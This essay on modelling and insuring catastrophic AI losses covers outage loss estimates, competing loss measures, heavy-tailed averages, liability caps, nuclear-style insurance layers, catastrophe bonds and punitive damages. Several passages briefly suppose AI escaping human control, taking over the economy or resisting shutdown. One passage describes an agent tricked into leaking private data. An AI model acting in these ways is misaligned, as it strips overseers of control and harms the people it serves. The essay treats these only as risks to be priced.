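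The example's event list also includes no outages between 8 hours and three days long, although several recent outages fall in that range. Exchange Online had another outage of 15.4 hours in August 2026. The Amazon Web Services failure of October 2025 lasted 15 to 16 hours, according to Risk & Insurance's *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M*. If provider A also had one 24-hour outage a year, costing the insurer $15 million each time, the average annual insured loss would rise from $18.5 million to $33.5 million. When an outage is only slightly longer than the waiting period, the insured loss depends more on the policy wording than on anything the provider does. A policy with a 12-hour waiting period covers 3.4 hours of a 15.4-hour outage, while one with an 8-hour waiting period covers 7.4 hours.

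Loss estimates vary widely even after an event's length and cause are known. CyberCube put insured losses from the Amazon outage at between $38 million and $581 million. For the Microsoft outage, *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) reports that CyberCube expected less than $100 million while the broker Acrisure estimated $700 million. Nir Perry, Cyberwrite's chief executive, told Hinton that the gap depends on how many customers the outage affected.

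The example also assumes that each firm's policy covers accidental failures at outside suppliers and that the firm can prove it lost income. That proof may be difficult for the many firms that phoned their customers or caught up the next day. In Cyberwrite's extreme case, insurers would pay about 10% of the loss. Worldwide, insurance covers an estimated 1% of cyber losses, according to a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The example's 36% is far higher, mainly because every firm in it has a policy.

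### Where the four positions would get the numbers

The brokers at Marsh Re would start from the cloud outages already in cyber models and add provider A to the list. Munich Re's *Cloud Outages* introduces a framework they could use for outage scenarios, which Munich Re wrote with Axis, Gallagher Re and Moody's. They would probably object that a daily loss of $100,000 is too high, because Marsh Re expected most losses from the Microsoft outage to be limited to "short-term productivity and operational delays", and its team had earlier made a similar argument about AI tools. At $20,000 a day, the average annual insured loss falls to $6 million and the shared flaw costs the insurer $410 million. The lower figure is reasonable today for firms that use AI to draft documents, but not for firms whose product is an AI agent.

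Laux and colleagues at CyberCube would place all four events in their "supply chain and dependency failure" family, then ask which other policies might pay. For example, a firm that has to stop work may break contracts with its own customers, who could sue. Their grid would add columns to the example, but it would not supply any rates.

The causal modellers would try to derive the 0.005. For instance, they might estimate that researchers find a serious flaw in a widely used AI technique once a decade, that one in four such flaws affects every provider, and that one in five of those takes three weeks to fix:

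0.1 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.005

But if each number could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the return period could be anywhere from 25 to 1,600 years. That range covers every version of the shared flaw listed in the sensitivity table, so the insurer couldn't use the derivation to determine whether its 1-in-200 loss is $300 million or $1 billion.

Trout and colleagues would leave the rate column blank for now and use the $1 billion loss to decide how much to cover. An insurer that can afford to lose only $400 million could cover 400 firms instead of 1,000, or keep all 1,000 and cut the limit for AI outages to $400,000 per firm, which would still cover the three-day outage in full. Capping losses this way is the best use of the shared-flaw scenario while its rate is a guess.

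### Catastrophes that don't fit the formula

Every loss in the example is the number of firms times the days of outage times a daily cost. The formula gives a loss of zero for an AI tax assistant that gives wrong advice for 20 weeks, because the assistant never stops working. Attacks and engineered pathogens also reach people who use no AI, so the share of firms that depend on provider A is a poor measure of who gets hurt. A misbehaving agent can do its damage in minutes, and if AI escapes human control, there may be no end date to put in the formula.

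The formula is also doubtful for the largest outage it covers, because the example uses the same daily loss per firm, $100,000, whether 300 firms stop or all 1,000 do. When 300 stop, their customers can go to competitors, who often gain the sales those firms lose. When all 1,000 stop, there may be no competitors to go to, and firms that supply each other can't restart separately. The daily loss per firm could then be well above or below $100,000.

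## Which losses should the model count?

The outage example could measure all losses in dollars because a firm that stops operating mainly loses income. Even there, insurers paid only 36% of the total. Attacks, pandemics and loss of control can also kill people or change who holds power. A catastrophe model could report any of the six measures below, and which event looks worst often depends on the choice.

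| Measure | Main users | What it omits | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured loss | Insurers and reinsurers | People without cover, losses above policy limits | Exclude AI from policies |
| Total economic loss | Governments, large companies | Harm that nobody has priced, often including deaths | Include or leave out indirect effects to suit the argument |
| Output lost over five years | Finance ministries, central banks | Destroyed assets, most of the harm from deaths, anything after year five | Choose a convenient baseline |
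| Deaths | Health agencies, safety regulators | Illness, poverty, the victims' ages | Count only deaths that AI provably caused |
| Healthy life-years lost | Health ministries | Lost money, lost freedom | Choose the weights for each illness |
| Lasting loss of human control | Governments, AI developers, safety researchers | How bad life is afterwards | Define "control" so loosely that nobody can lose it |

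An insurer deciding how much capital to hold needs the first row and can largely ignore the others. A government can't rely on the first row, because if every insurer excluded AI from its policies, insured AI losses would fall to almost nothing while the public suffered as much harm as before.

### What September 11 cost

Trout and colleagues put the cost of the September 11 attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including lost output. Loss of life accounts for only $14 billion of that and property for $42 billion, and they attribute most of the rest to fear. The original studies broadly support this account, but some of the figures cover less than their labels suggest.

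*Total Economic Consequences of Terrorist Attacks* (Rose and Blomberg, 2011) supports the property figure. It gives $22.7 billion, or about $42 billion after inflation. The $150 billion probably comes from a New York City Partnership study, which GAO's *Review of Studies of the Economic Impact of the September 11, 2001* (2002) calls the most comprehensive of the eight it examined. That study put direct and indirect losses from the World Trade Center attack at $83 billion, or about $154 billion with the same inflation adjustment.

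The evidence on fear comes from a separate model of the whole American economy, in which people flew and travelled less for nearly two years. This caused more than 80% of the lost output. But about 95% of the roughly 1,100 firms around the towers relocated, which cut their direct losses from a potential $43 billion to $12 billion. A model of total economic loss therefore has to predict how people and businesses will react, as well as what the attack destroys.

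Trout and colleagues' $14 billion for loss of life is the weakest number. *9/11 Terrorism* (Nanto, 2004) gives $7.8 billion before inflation, which is the lifetime earnings that 2,780 New York workers lost, about $2.8 million each. That leaves out the value of a life beyond earnings. The U.S. Department of Transportation now uses $14.2 million per death when it assesses safety measures. At that value, the 2,973 deaths come to $42 billion, three times the $14 billion estimate and as much as the property damage.

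| What the figure counts | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Lost earnings of New York workers who died | $7.8 billion | Nanto |
| Property in and around the World Trade Center | $22.7 billion | Rose and Blomberg |
| Insured losses | About $34 billion | Nanto |
| Deaths at $14.2 million each | $42 billion | Calculated from the U.S. Department of Transportation value |
| American output lost, range of most estimates | $35 billion to $109 billion | Rose and Blomberg |
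| Direct and indirect losses from the World Trade Center attack | $83 billion | GAO |
| Shortfall in world output against forecasts | About $300 billion | Nanto |

The largest figure is almost 40 times the smallest. Differences in price levels between the rows explain little of the gap. Nanto warns that the attacks did not cause all of the $300 billion shortfall, and that adding lost growth to other costs can count the same loss twice.

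Insured losses are a very poor measure of deaths. In a breakdown by the Insurance Information Institute, life insurance made up 3% of insured losses and workers' compensation 6%, while business interruption made up 33%.

A total can also be too low if it subtracts insured losses, because an insurance payment only moves a loss to somebody else. The New York study estimated that insurance, federal payments and extra economic activity would cover $67 billion of the $83 billion, but the remaining $16 billion would understate the true cost.

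### What Covid-19 cost the United States

Trout and colleagues say that the direct health losses from Covid-19 exceeded $10 trillion in the United States alone. Cutler and Summers made the original calculation in *Appendix to “The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus”*, estimating $8.6 trillion of harm to health and $7.6 trillion of lost output. Adjusted for inflation since 2020, the health losses come to roughly $11 trillion, so Trout and colleagues' figure is right, and the full estimate matches the $20 trillion they give for the whole pandemic.

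But Cutler and Summers made their forecast in autumn 2020, when the official death count was about 190,000, and they assumed 625,000 deaths in total. The Institute for Progress notes that more Americans died than that, and adds $0.8 trillion to $1.7 trillion for lost education, which the original forecast left out.

The dollar value assigned to each life affects the estimated loss as much as the number of deaths does. Cutler and Summers used $7 million, which they considered conservative. The Department of Transportation's value for 2020 was $11.6 million, which would raise the cost of the same deaths from $4.4 trillion to about $7.3 trillion.

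Healthy life-years give a different ranking. This measure counts a year in poor health as a fraction of a healthy year. Cutler and Summers treated a year of anxiety or depression as a loss of 0.2 healthy years, and the lasting effects of severe Covid as a 35% loss of quality of life. The last column below also assumes that everyone who died or survived with lasting illness would otherwise have had ten more healthy years.

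| Harm | People affected | Cost | Healthy life-years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 625,000 | $4.4 trillion | 6.3 million |
| Lasting illness | 1.1 million | $2.6 trillion | 3.7 million |
| A year of anxiety or depression | 79 million | $1.6 trillion | 15.8 million |

Mental illness is the smallest of the three harms in dollars but the largest in healthy life-years, because Cutler and Summers valued a life at $7 million and a healthy year at $100,000. Each death therefore counted as much as 70 healthy years, though more than half of the people who had died by then were about 75 or older. Deaths would match mental illness in healthy life-years only if each one meant the loss of 25 healthy years.

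Lost output per death also varies widely between events. Hutubessy, Agarwal and Aryaputri (2024), in *A finance and health collaboration to counter pandemic threats*, cite estimates of about 15 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021 and $13.8 trillion of output lost through 2024. That is about $0.9 million per death. The highest of the main estimates for September 11 works out to $37 million per death, so a model that ranked events by lost output would give far more weight to a death from terrorism than to one from disease.

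### Five-year output at risk

The scenarios that Lloyd's publishes with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies use lost output as their common measure. The calculation starts with a forecast of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, for the next five years without the event. It then subtracts the forecast with the event and adds up the gaps:

Five-year loss = Σ (GDP without the event − GDP with the event), for years 1 to 5

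Each Lloyd's scenario has three severities (major, severe and extreme), and the headline figure is the average of their losses, weighted by probability. For the pandemic scenario, Lloyd's gives an average of $13.6 trillion, with a range from 1.1% to 6.4% of world GDP over the five years.

These are losses if the event happens. Lloyd's also gives an expected loss, which multiplies the five-year loss by the chance of the event in that period. For a volcanic eruption, Lloyd's puts the loss at $1.6 trillion and the expected loss at $14 billion, which implies a chance of about 0.9% in five years. Lloyd's also calls the expected loss the "average annual loss" in its glossary, but by its own definitions the figure covers five years. Dividing it by five gives a yearly average of $2.8 billion.

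The measure is appealing mainly because it can put very different threats on one scale. In Actuarial Post's *New model by Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies for Lloyd's*, Daniel Ralph, the centre's academic director, says that it can compare a market collapse with a deadly natural disaster. An earlier index used a ten-year version of the measure for 301 cities.

A five-year window is too short to capture some losses in full. The forecasts behind Cutler and Summers' estimate show $5.4 trillion of output lost from 2020 to 2024 and $7.6 trillion by 2030, when GDP would still have been 1% below its old path. The window misses even more of a permanent loss. Over five years, a disaster that cuts output by 10% for one year scores about the same as one that cuts it by 2% forever.

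AI also makes the baseline unusually easy to manipulate. If the world economy produces $110 trillion a year, a baseline with 6% annual growth yields $56 trillion more output over five years than one with 3%. That is more than the loss in Lloyd's most extreme pandemic scenario. An analyst who expects an AI boom could therefore score a cautious delay in releasing AI models as a greater catastrophe than that pandemic.

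A model that measures loss as lost output could count a catastrophe as a gain. If AI systems took control of the economy and ran it efficiently, GDP might rise while people lost any say over what it produced.

### When the cap decides the average

Policy limits cap insured losses, but the only cap on losses to society is the value of everything people own. The average loss sometimes depends almost entirely on the largest loss the modeller chooses to include.

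Consider only losses above $1 billion, and let *x* be the size of a loss in billions. If the chance of exceeding *x* is 1/*x*, one loss in ten exceeds $10 billion and one in 100 exceeds $100 billion. To find the average when every loss above a cap *c* counts as *c*, the modeller adds up the chances of exceeding each size:

Capped mean = 1 + ∫₁^*c* P(loss > *x*) d*x*

This gives 1 + ln *c* for a chance of 1/*x*, and 2√*c* − 1 for a chance of 1/√*x*.

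| Chance of exceeding *x* | Mean, capped at $1 trillion | Mean, capped at $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1/*x*² | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 1/*x* | $7.9 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 1/√*x* | $62 billion | $631 billion |

The cap makes no difference in the first row, because huge losses are too rare to affect the mean. In the last row, raising the cap a hundredfold raises the mean about tenfold. Without a cap, the means in the last two rows are infinite.

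Running more simulations doesn't help. If a loss from the last row occurs once every 50 years, a simulation of 10,000 years contains about 200 of them, and the largest has an even chance of exceeding $84 trillion. That one loss would add more than $400 billion to the average of the 200. Another run with different random numbers could give a very different average.

Past losses wouldn't settle which row is right, either. Among ten recorded losses above $1 billion, the chance that none exceeds $100 billion is 90% if the second row is right and 35% if the third is. Ten losses with none above $100 billion would therefore favour the second row but not rule out the third.

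### Weitzman's argument and the replies

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman made an argument of this kind about climate change. Scientists don't know exactly how much the planet will warm, and they have little data on how likely extreme outcomes are. Weitzman showed that learning from so little data can leave a heavy tail, in which outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse.

The other half of the argument is that an extra dollar matters more to people the poorer they are. In one common formula, that dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to people whose living standards have fallen to 1% of today's, and a million times as much at 0.1%. If the first outcome has a 1 in 1,000 chance, it adds 10 to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future. If the second has a 1 in 10,000 chance, it adds 100. When each worse outcome adds more than the last, the total has no limit, and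 society should apparently give up almost everything today to protect a little of the future.

Weitzman, who didn't expect anyone to follow that advice, was warning that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can give almost any answer for a heavy-tailed risk, depending on how the analyst treats the worst cases.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the infinite result depends on special assumptions. People accept small risks of death every day, for example by driving to save time, so they evidently don't treat even the worst outcome as infinitely bad. If the value of a dollar has an upper limit, the result is finite. Robert Pindyck added that, with such a limit, a thin-tailed risk can justify as much spending as a heavy-tailed one. He also pointed out that the world faces several possible catastrophes and can't spend most of its income on preventing each of them.

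A third reply is that people can learn as the planet warms and change their policies in time. That is reasonable for warming, which takes decades, but much less reassuring for an AI catastrophe that could unfold in days.

The replies rebut the infinite result, but the estimate still depends on the cap, because Nordhaus's upper limit is itself a cap that somebody has to choose. An average annual loss for AI that includes human extinction would mostly reflect that choice.

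### Should deaths and extinction have a price?

The case for a single scale is that governments have to compare unlike things. A safety rule might cost companies $2 billion and prevent 300 deaths. At $14.2 million per death, preventing them is worth $4.3 billion, so the rule is worthwhile. A government that refused to price the deaths would still have to accept or reject the rule, and its decision would imply a price.

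Leaving deaths out of the dollar total can lead people to ignore them. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses it prevents by limiting fine particles and ozone. It said its past estimates were too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). OPB's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reports that the change came in a rule that weakened limits on power plant turbines. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method of pricing health risks, told Planet Detroit that giving saved lives a value of zero was unprecedented.

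The method is much less convincing for extinction. The $14.2 million reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. Multiplying $14.2 million by 8 billion people gives $114 quadrillion, roughly a thousand times what the world produces in a year. Nobody could pay that much, so the total isn't a price in the ordinary sense.

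It also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. The table assumes 100 million births a year for as long as humanity lasts, and a discount rate that gives lives slightly less weight the later they begin.

| Whose lives count | Lives, after discounting | Value at $14.2 million each |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 billion | $114 quadrillion |
| Future people too, discounted at 3% a year | 11 billion | $161 quadrillion |
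| Future people too, discounted at 1% a year | 18 billion | $256 quadrillion |
| Future people too, discounted at 0.1% a year | 108 billion | $1,534 quadrillion |

Philosophers disagree about which row is right. Some think people who never exist lose nothing, which supports the first row. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, because it would also end humanity's future. In a simple death count, the two wars differ by only 80 million lives.

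Readers could not tell from a single dollar figure which of these views produced it. It is better to put a dollar value on ordinary deaths when comparing safety measures, publish that value, and report extinction as a separate number. The EPA case shows the danger of leaving a loss out of the total, so the extinction number has to appear wherever the dollar total does.

### Several curves and one threshold

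A catastrophe model can produce several measures of loss without much extra work, because the events and their rates stay the same and each event just needs a loss figure for each measure. The four events here are invented.

| Event | Yearly rate | Insured loss | Output lost over five years | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider outage | 0.02 | $5 billion | $20 billion | 0 |
| Court ruling against a common AI practice | 0.01 | $60 billion | $10 billion | 0 |
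| Attack on a power grid | 0.004 | $20 billion | $600 billion | 5,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.002 | $50 billion | $14 trillion | 10 million |

The modeller sorts the events separately for each measure to get an exceedance curve for each.

| | Insured loss | Output lost over five years | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-in-50 year | $5 billion | $20 billion | 0 |
| 1-in-200 year | $60 billion | $600 billion | 5,000 |
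| 1-in-1,000 year | $60 billion | $14 trillion | 10 million |
| Yearly average | $0.9 billion | $31 billion | 20,020 |

The court ruling causes about two thirds of the average insured loss but almost none of the lost output. The pandemic causes about 90% of the lost output and nearly all the deaths, but adds only 11% to the average insured loss. An insurer and a health ministry could therefore use the same model and reasonably worry about different events. Figures in the same row can also come from different events. In the 1-in-1,000 row, for example, the insured loss comes from the ruling and the deaths come from the pandemic, so the modeller should name the event next to each loss.

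Extinction and lasting loss of control need a separate line with a yearly probability and no loss amount. The modeller has to define the threshold in advance, for example as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, or ten years in which no government can shut down or replace the AI systems that run essential services. The line might read "1 in 10,000 a year, with estimates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100".

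Such a probability would rest on opinion, and opinions differ sharply. *Here Are Some AI Doomsday Scenarios* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council on severe risks, who dismisses the arguments for such scenarios as science fiction. If the probability is on a separate line, a reader who agrees with him can set it to zero, and one who thinks it far too low can raise it, without changing any of the three curves.

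## What happens to the model when losses cannot be paid?

A hurricane model's financial module assumes that whoever owes money can pay it. This assumption fails for the largest AI losses because policies have limits, insurers and AI companies can go bankrupt, and in the worst case nobody survives to make or receive a payment.

| Where payment stops | What the module gets wrong | What the model can still do |
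|---|---|---|
| Policy limit | Nothing, though it ignores the loss above the limit | Price the cover |
| Insurer's capital | It counts claims that the insurer can't pay | Show how much capital to hold and how many policies to sell |
| Defendant's assets | It counts damages that victims will never collect | Help set compulsory cover and the size of a public scheme |
| Nobody left to pay or be paid | Any payment figure at all | Compare precautions |

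### Where the money runs out

Suppose an AI developer has $20 billion of assets and $300 million of liability cover. The cover figure is realistic. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites press reporting that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks.

| Harm to other people | Insurers pay | Developer pays | Nobody pays |
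|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $200 million | $0 | $0 |
| $10 billion | $300 million | $9.7 billion | $0 |
| $500 billion | $300 million | $20 billion | $479.7 billion |

A court could award the full $500 billion in the last row, but the victims would collect about 4% of it.

The insurer can fail too. In the earlier outage example, a flaw shared by every AI provider left one insurer owing $1 billion to 1,000 firms. If it has only $400 million, each firm with a $1 million claim gets $400,000, but the module still records $1 billion of insured loss.

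Supplier contracts can limit what a customer recovers before any insurance limit applies. OpenAI's standard terms cap what it owes a business customer at the previous 12 months of fees, according to CSIS. Under those terms, a hospital that pays $2 million a year for a model and loses $50 million through a defect would recover at most $2 million from OpenAI. The main exception is intellectual property, where the big developers protect customers against claims. An AI version of the financial module would therefore need to include the terms of supplier contracts as well as insurance policies.

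The prospect of bankruptcy also weakens the incentive to prevent a disaster. Suppose a precaution costs the developer $100 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of the $500 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. The precaution saves society $500 million a year on average. But the developer can lose no more than its $20 billion, so the precaution saves it only $20 million a year, less than it costs. The law professor Gabriel Weil writes in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that once damages exceed a company's assets and insurance, causing more harm makes no difference to its finances.

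### Six criteria and four tiers

Insurers have long had tests for which risks they can cover, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses six. Losses should happen by chance, and someone should be able to estimate their probability and size. One customer's loss should be independent of another's, and the largest possible loss should be limited. The premium should be acceptable to both insurer and customer. Customers shouldn't cause losses deliberately or stop taking care once they are insured.

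The paper compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, existing types of policy and exclusions. It sorts the threats into four tiers.

| Tier | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Insurers openly offer cover | Invented facts in AI output, or a model that gradually becomes less accurate |
| 2. Policies are silent | An attack that runs up a company's AI bill |
| 3. Insurers exclude it | AI-generated drawings and specifications, under some design professionals' policies |
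| 4. Outside ordinary private insurance | The failure of a foundation model that many firms share |

The fourth tier also contains two problems that need less new thinking. The first is an AI agent that can access private data, read untrusted material and send messages out. Such an agent is easy to trick into leaking the data, and the remedy is to remove one of these three abilities. The second is a company that lies about its use of AI, and insurers have always refused to cover deliberate lies.

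Leung and colleagues consider shared model failure the only new insurability problem of the three. It meets the criterion of chance, but not those of independence, bounded loss and an affordable premium. They found no public product that covers the accumulated losses from such a failure.

Their conclusion about the bound on losses is too strong for an insurer that has set its limits, since the outage insurer can't owe more than 1,000 policies times $1 million, or $1 billion. The premium is the harder problem. At the assumed rate of 0.005 a year, the shared flaw costs the insurer an average of $5,000 per policy each year, but the insurer needs $1 billion on hand to survive it. If investors want 10% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer must earn $100 million a year to pay them, or $100,000 per policy. That is 20 times the average loss and 10% of the limit, while Trout puts typical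 cyber premiums at between 0.05% and 0.5% of the limit. An insurer could reduce the cost by using the same capital to back hurricane policies, since the two disasters seldom coincide, but probably not enough to make the cover cheap.

### Exclusions filed, limits still low

The market has moved quickly since insurers first got standard wording for AI exclusions in January 2026. According to CSIS, more than 60 American property and casualty insurers have filed to use exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. In July Verisk confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents. A filing gives an insurer the right to exclude AI, but the insurer may choose not to. AIG, for instance, said it had no current plans to use the exclusions.

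Specialist insurers sell explicit AI cover with maximum limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. The largest AI developers can buy more, but apparently only up to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, well short of the claims they face. Anthropic is paying its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

Counts of what insurers cover differ widely. Leung and colleagues found that insurers offered cover in 53% of the cases where their position could be identified and excluded it in 20%. In a Geneva Association table that CSIS reproduces, 80% of the entries are exclusions. The first count includes 14 specialist AI products, while the second maps AI risks against eight ordinary types of policy, many of which would never have covered the risk in question. The first also relies on marketing material, so Leung and colleagues treat their figure for cover as an upper bound.

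Insurers also don't offer the most cover where incidents are most common. In a companion study of 3,054 public AI incidents, Leung and colleagues found none caused by a model's gradual loss of accuracy, which seven products cover. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent problem, and only three products cover it. A modeller who used the number of products as a sign of risk would wrongly rank gradual loss of accuracy above deepfake fraud.

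### Three layers for a nuclear accident

American nuclear law shows how to pay for losses that no single company could bear. Electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors in the 1950s because they couldn't get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory, set out who was liable and committed the government to covering the largest losses. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers now pay roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively pays the next $13 billion or so, and the government pays the rest.

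| Damage from one accident | Insurers | Nuclear industry | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | $0 | $0 |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $9.5 billion | $0 |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $13 billion | $86.5 billion |

The industry pays its layer after an accident, through a charge on every operator. This gives each company a reason to care how its competitors run their reactors. The government has made a modest profit from the scheme so far.

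The middle layer would be much weaker for AI than for nuclear power. Split among about 100 reactors, $13 billion comes to about $130 million each. If five AI developers shared the same bill, each would owe $2.6 billion, possibly just as their customers and investors were leaving. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophic AI failure could set off a stock market crash. If two of the five developers went bankrupt, the layer would shrink to $7.8 billion. The module should therefore sample the developers' finances jointly with the disaster, rather than assume that the industry pays in full.

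CSIS also points out that nuclear reactors are at known sites and an accident happens at one of them, while a defect in a foundation model could cause losses at thousands of companies in different industries with no common regulator. That makes it much harder to say when the public layer should start to pay.

### What each layer would need from a model

The proposals for AI add catastrophe bonds to the nuclear arrangement. The last column below is an inference from who stands to gain.

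| Layer | What it needs from a model | Who might bias the model |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | Average loss up to the limit, and how many customers one event hits | Insurers chasing market share, downwards |
| Developers' mutual | Each member's share of the risk | Every member, downwards for itself and upwards for its rivals |
| Catastrophe bonds | The chance that a measurable trigger occurs | The bond's issuer, downwards |
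| State | The chance and size of losses above the private layers | Developers who want cheap cover, downwards, or an agency that wants a bigger budget, upwards |

An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, which should discourage it from being too optimistic. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, therefore prefers compulsory insurance to safety auditors, whom developers would choose. But a rare disaster may happen long after the underwriter has collected a bonus and left. Trout would accept only insurers with a high credit rating, partly so that they could resist pressure from AI companies to charge too little.

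A mutual is an insurer that its customers own. Nuclear operators have one, and AI developers could form another to cover each other's catastrophe losses. The members know the technology, could lend engineers to the mutual and would share the benefit of safety research. But they would also share an interest in a catastrophe model that makes AI look safe. An outside reinsurer with money at stake would be a useful check, because it would gain nothing from underestimating the risk.

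Investors in a catastrophe bond put money into a trust and receive interest well above the normal rate. If a defined event happens, they lose some or all of that money, which goes to pay claims. Because the cash is already in the trust, this is the only layer of cover that can't go bankrupt. Catastrophe bonds are expensive, though, and provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, according to Trout and colleagues.

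The main technical obstacle to issuing a catastrophe bond for AI is the trigger. It is easy to check whether an AI provider has been offline for ten days, but a bond with that trigger would pay nothing if the provider's model gave bad tax advice for 20 weeks. Leung and colleagues think nobody has issued such a bond because there is no accepted trigger.

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) argue that bonds could cover what insurers can't and push developers towards tougher safety standards. Others hope that the bonds' prices would reveal what investors think the risk is. Trout and colleagues doubt this, because investors know far less than the developers and somebody would still have to pay for a proper assessment. Even a perfectly informed bond market would leave human extinction out of the price, because investors lose nothing extra by ignoring an event that nobody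 would survive to collect on.

### A state layer in stages

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a public backstop but not activate it yet. The government would first build a database of AI incidents, and state regulators would identify which losses businesses can't insure. Congress could judge how large the public layer should be, or whether the country needs one, only after both steps. Any public layer would cover losses beyond what insurers and the industry pay, as in nuclear law.

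The law would have to define in advance which kinds of model failure count, the total loss at which the state starts to pay, and which official certifies the event. Vague wording can lead to long disputes. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers after the NotPetya cyber attack of 2017, and the two sides fought until 2024 over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied.

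A free backstop for the worst losses can make developers less careful even in years when it pays nothing. Trout and colleagues cite evidence of this from the American terrorism scheme, which they describe as a straight subsidy. CSIS therefore isn't quite right to argue that the backstop would cost nothing if AI turns out to be insurable and the backstop never pays. A flat fee has a similar weakness. The US oil spill fund charges a fixed tax per barrel, so a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one.

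The state could instead charge developers according to their risk. If the developer in the earlier example now carries $2 billion of insurance, its own assets and that insurance cover $22 billion of the $500 billion disaster, leaving $478 billion for the state. An annual fee of 0.2% of that would be $956 million. The $100 million precaution would halve the fee, saving the developer $478 million, so it would be well worth buying. Without the fee, the precaution would save the developer and its insurer only $22 million between them.

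*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes a scheme of this kind, with compulsory fees based on a survey of experts. Some of the best-informed experts work for the companies that would pay. A modeller would also have to defend the 0.2%, because at 2% the fee would be almost half of everything the developer owns. The state has some information that private insurers lack. Trout and colleagues suggest that it share summary scores from classified tests of how AI models could help weapon makers or hackers.

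### Weil's charge for near misses

Courts could also make developers pay for a catastrophe before it happens. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* starts from the premise that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Weil would therefore add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been one of these disasters. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is to make the damages developers expect to pay roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause.

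In a simplified version, let *p* be the yearly chance of the disaster, *H* its harm and *q* the yearly chance of a near miss that ends in a successful lawsuit. The punitive damages *D* should then satisfy:

*q* × *D* = *p* × *H*, so *D* = *pH* / *q*

A $10 trillion disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 has an expected harm of $100 million a year. If a near miss has a 2% yearly chance, the damages for one would have to be $5 billion ($100 million divided by 0.02) to cover that expected harm. The developer with $20 billion could pay that, and would have a strong reason to avoid the near miss.

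The same formula fails for extinction. At the US government's value per life, killing everyone alive would do $114 quadrillion of harm. Even if the yearly chance were 1 in 100 million, the damages for a near miss would be $57 billion, and the developer would again be bankrupt. Weil would also require developers of more dangerous systems to carry more insurance, according to a Harvard College (2026) notice for a talk. Courts could then collect more, but far too little to cover the whole range.

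Developers might also prevent near misses without preventing the disaster. If a company cuts *q* from 2% to 0.2% by blocking only the small, visible accidents, its expected payments fall by 90% unless courts notice and raise damages tenfold. Weil accepts this problem in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and proposes higher damages for the kinds of harm whose prevention would also reduce the risk of disaster. That requires a causal model of both the smaller harms and the disaster, and a court would have to choose between the two sides' expert models.

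*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* also objects that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. It adds that suitable near misses could be hard to find and that the resulting signal to developers would be noisy. A yearly fee gives a clearer signal because it arrives before anything has gone wrong. But it relies on an official estimate of *p*, while Weil's courts would at least have a real accident to examine. Neither approach solves the problem that safety research benefits every developer while only one pays for it. Weil concedes that liability has this limit in a piece for the Institute for Law & AI.

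### Can insurers make AI safer?

One argument for all these layers is that they would compensate victims. Trout makes the bolder claim that insurance can prevent harm, if insurers' inspections, conditions and premiums reduce risk more than cover increases it by making policyholders careless.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers will reduce many AI risks, based on the history of cyber insurance. Cyber insurers lacked data on attacks and relied on questionnaires that missed important details. They often based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so better security earned little or no discount. They also didn't know which safeguards worked best, partly because the lawyers they hired sometimes kept investigators' findings out of the record. Schwarcz and Wolff fear that AI insurers will likewise help customers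 avoid liability without making their systems safer.

Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that even crude premiums rise with the amount of business a company does. A developer that deploys its AI more widely would pay more, which discourages reckless growth even if the insurer can't tell good safeguards from bad ones. Insurers can also refuse cover to companies without basic protections, as many cyber insurers now do.

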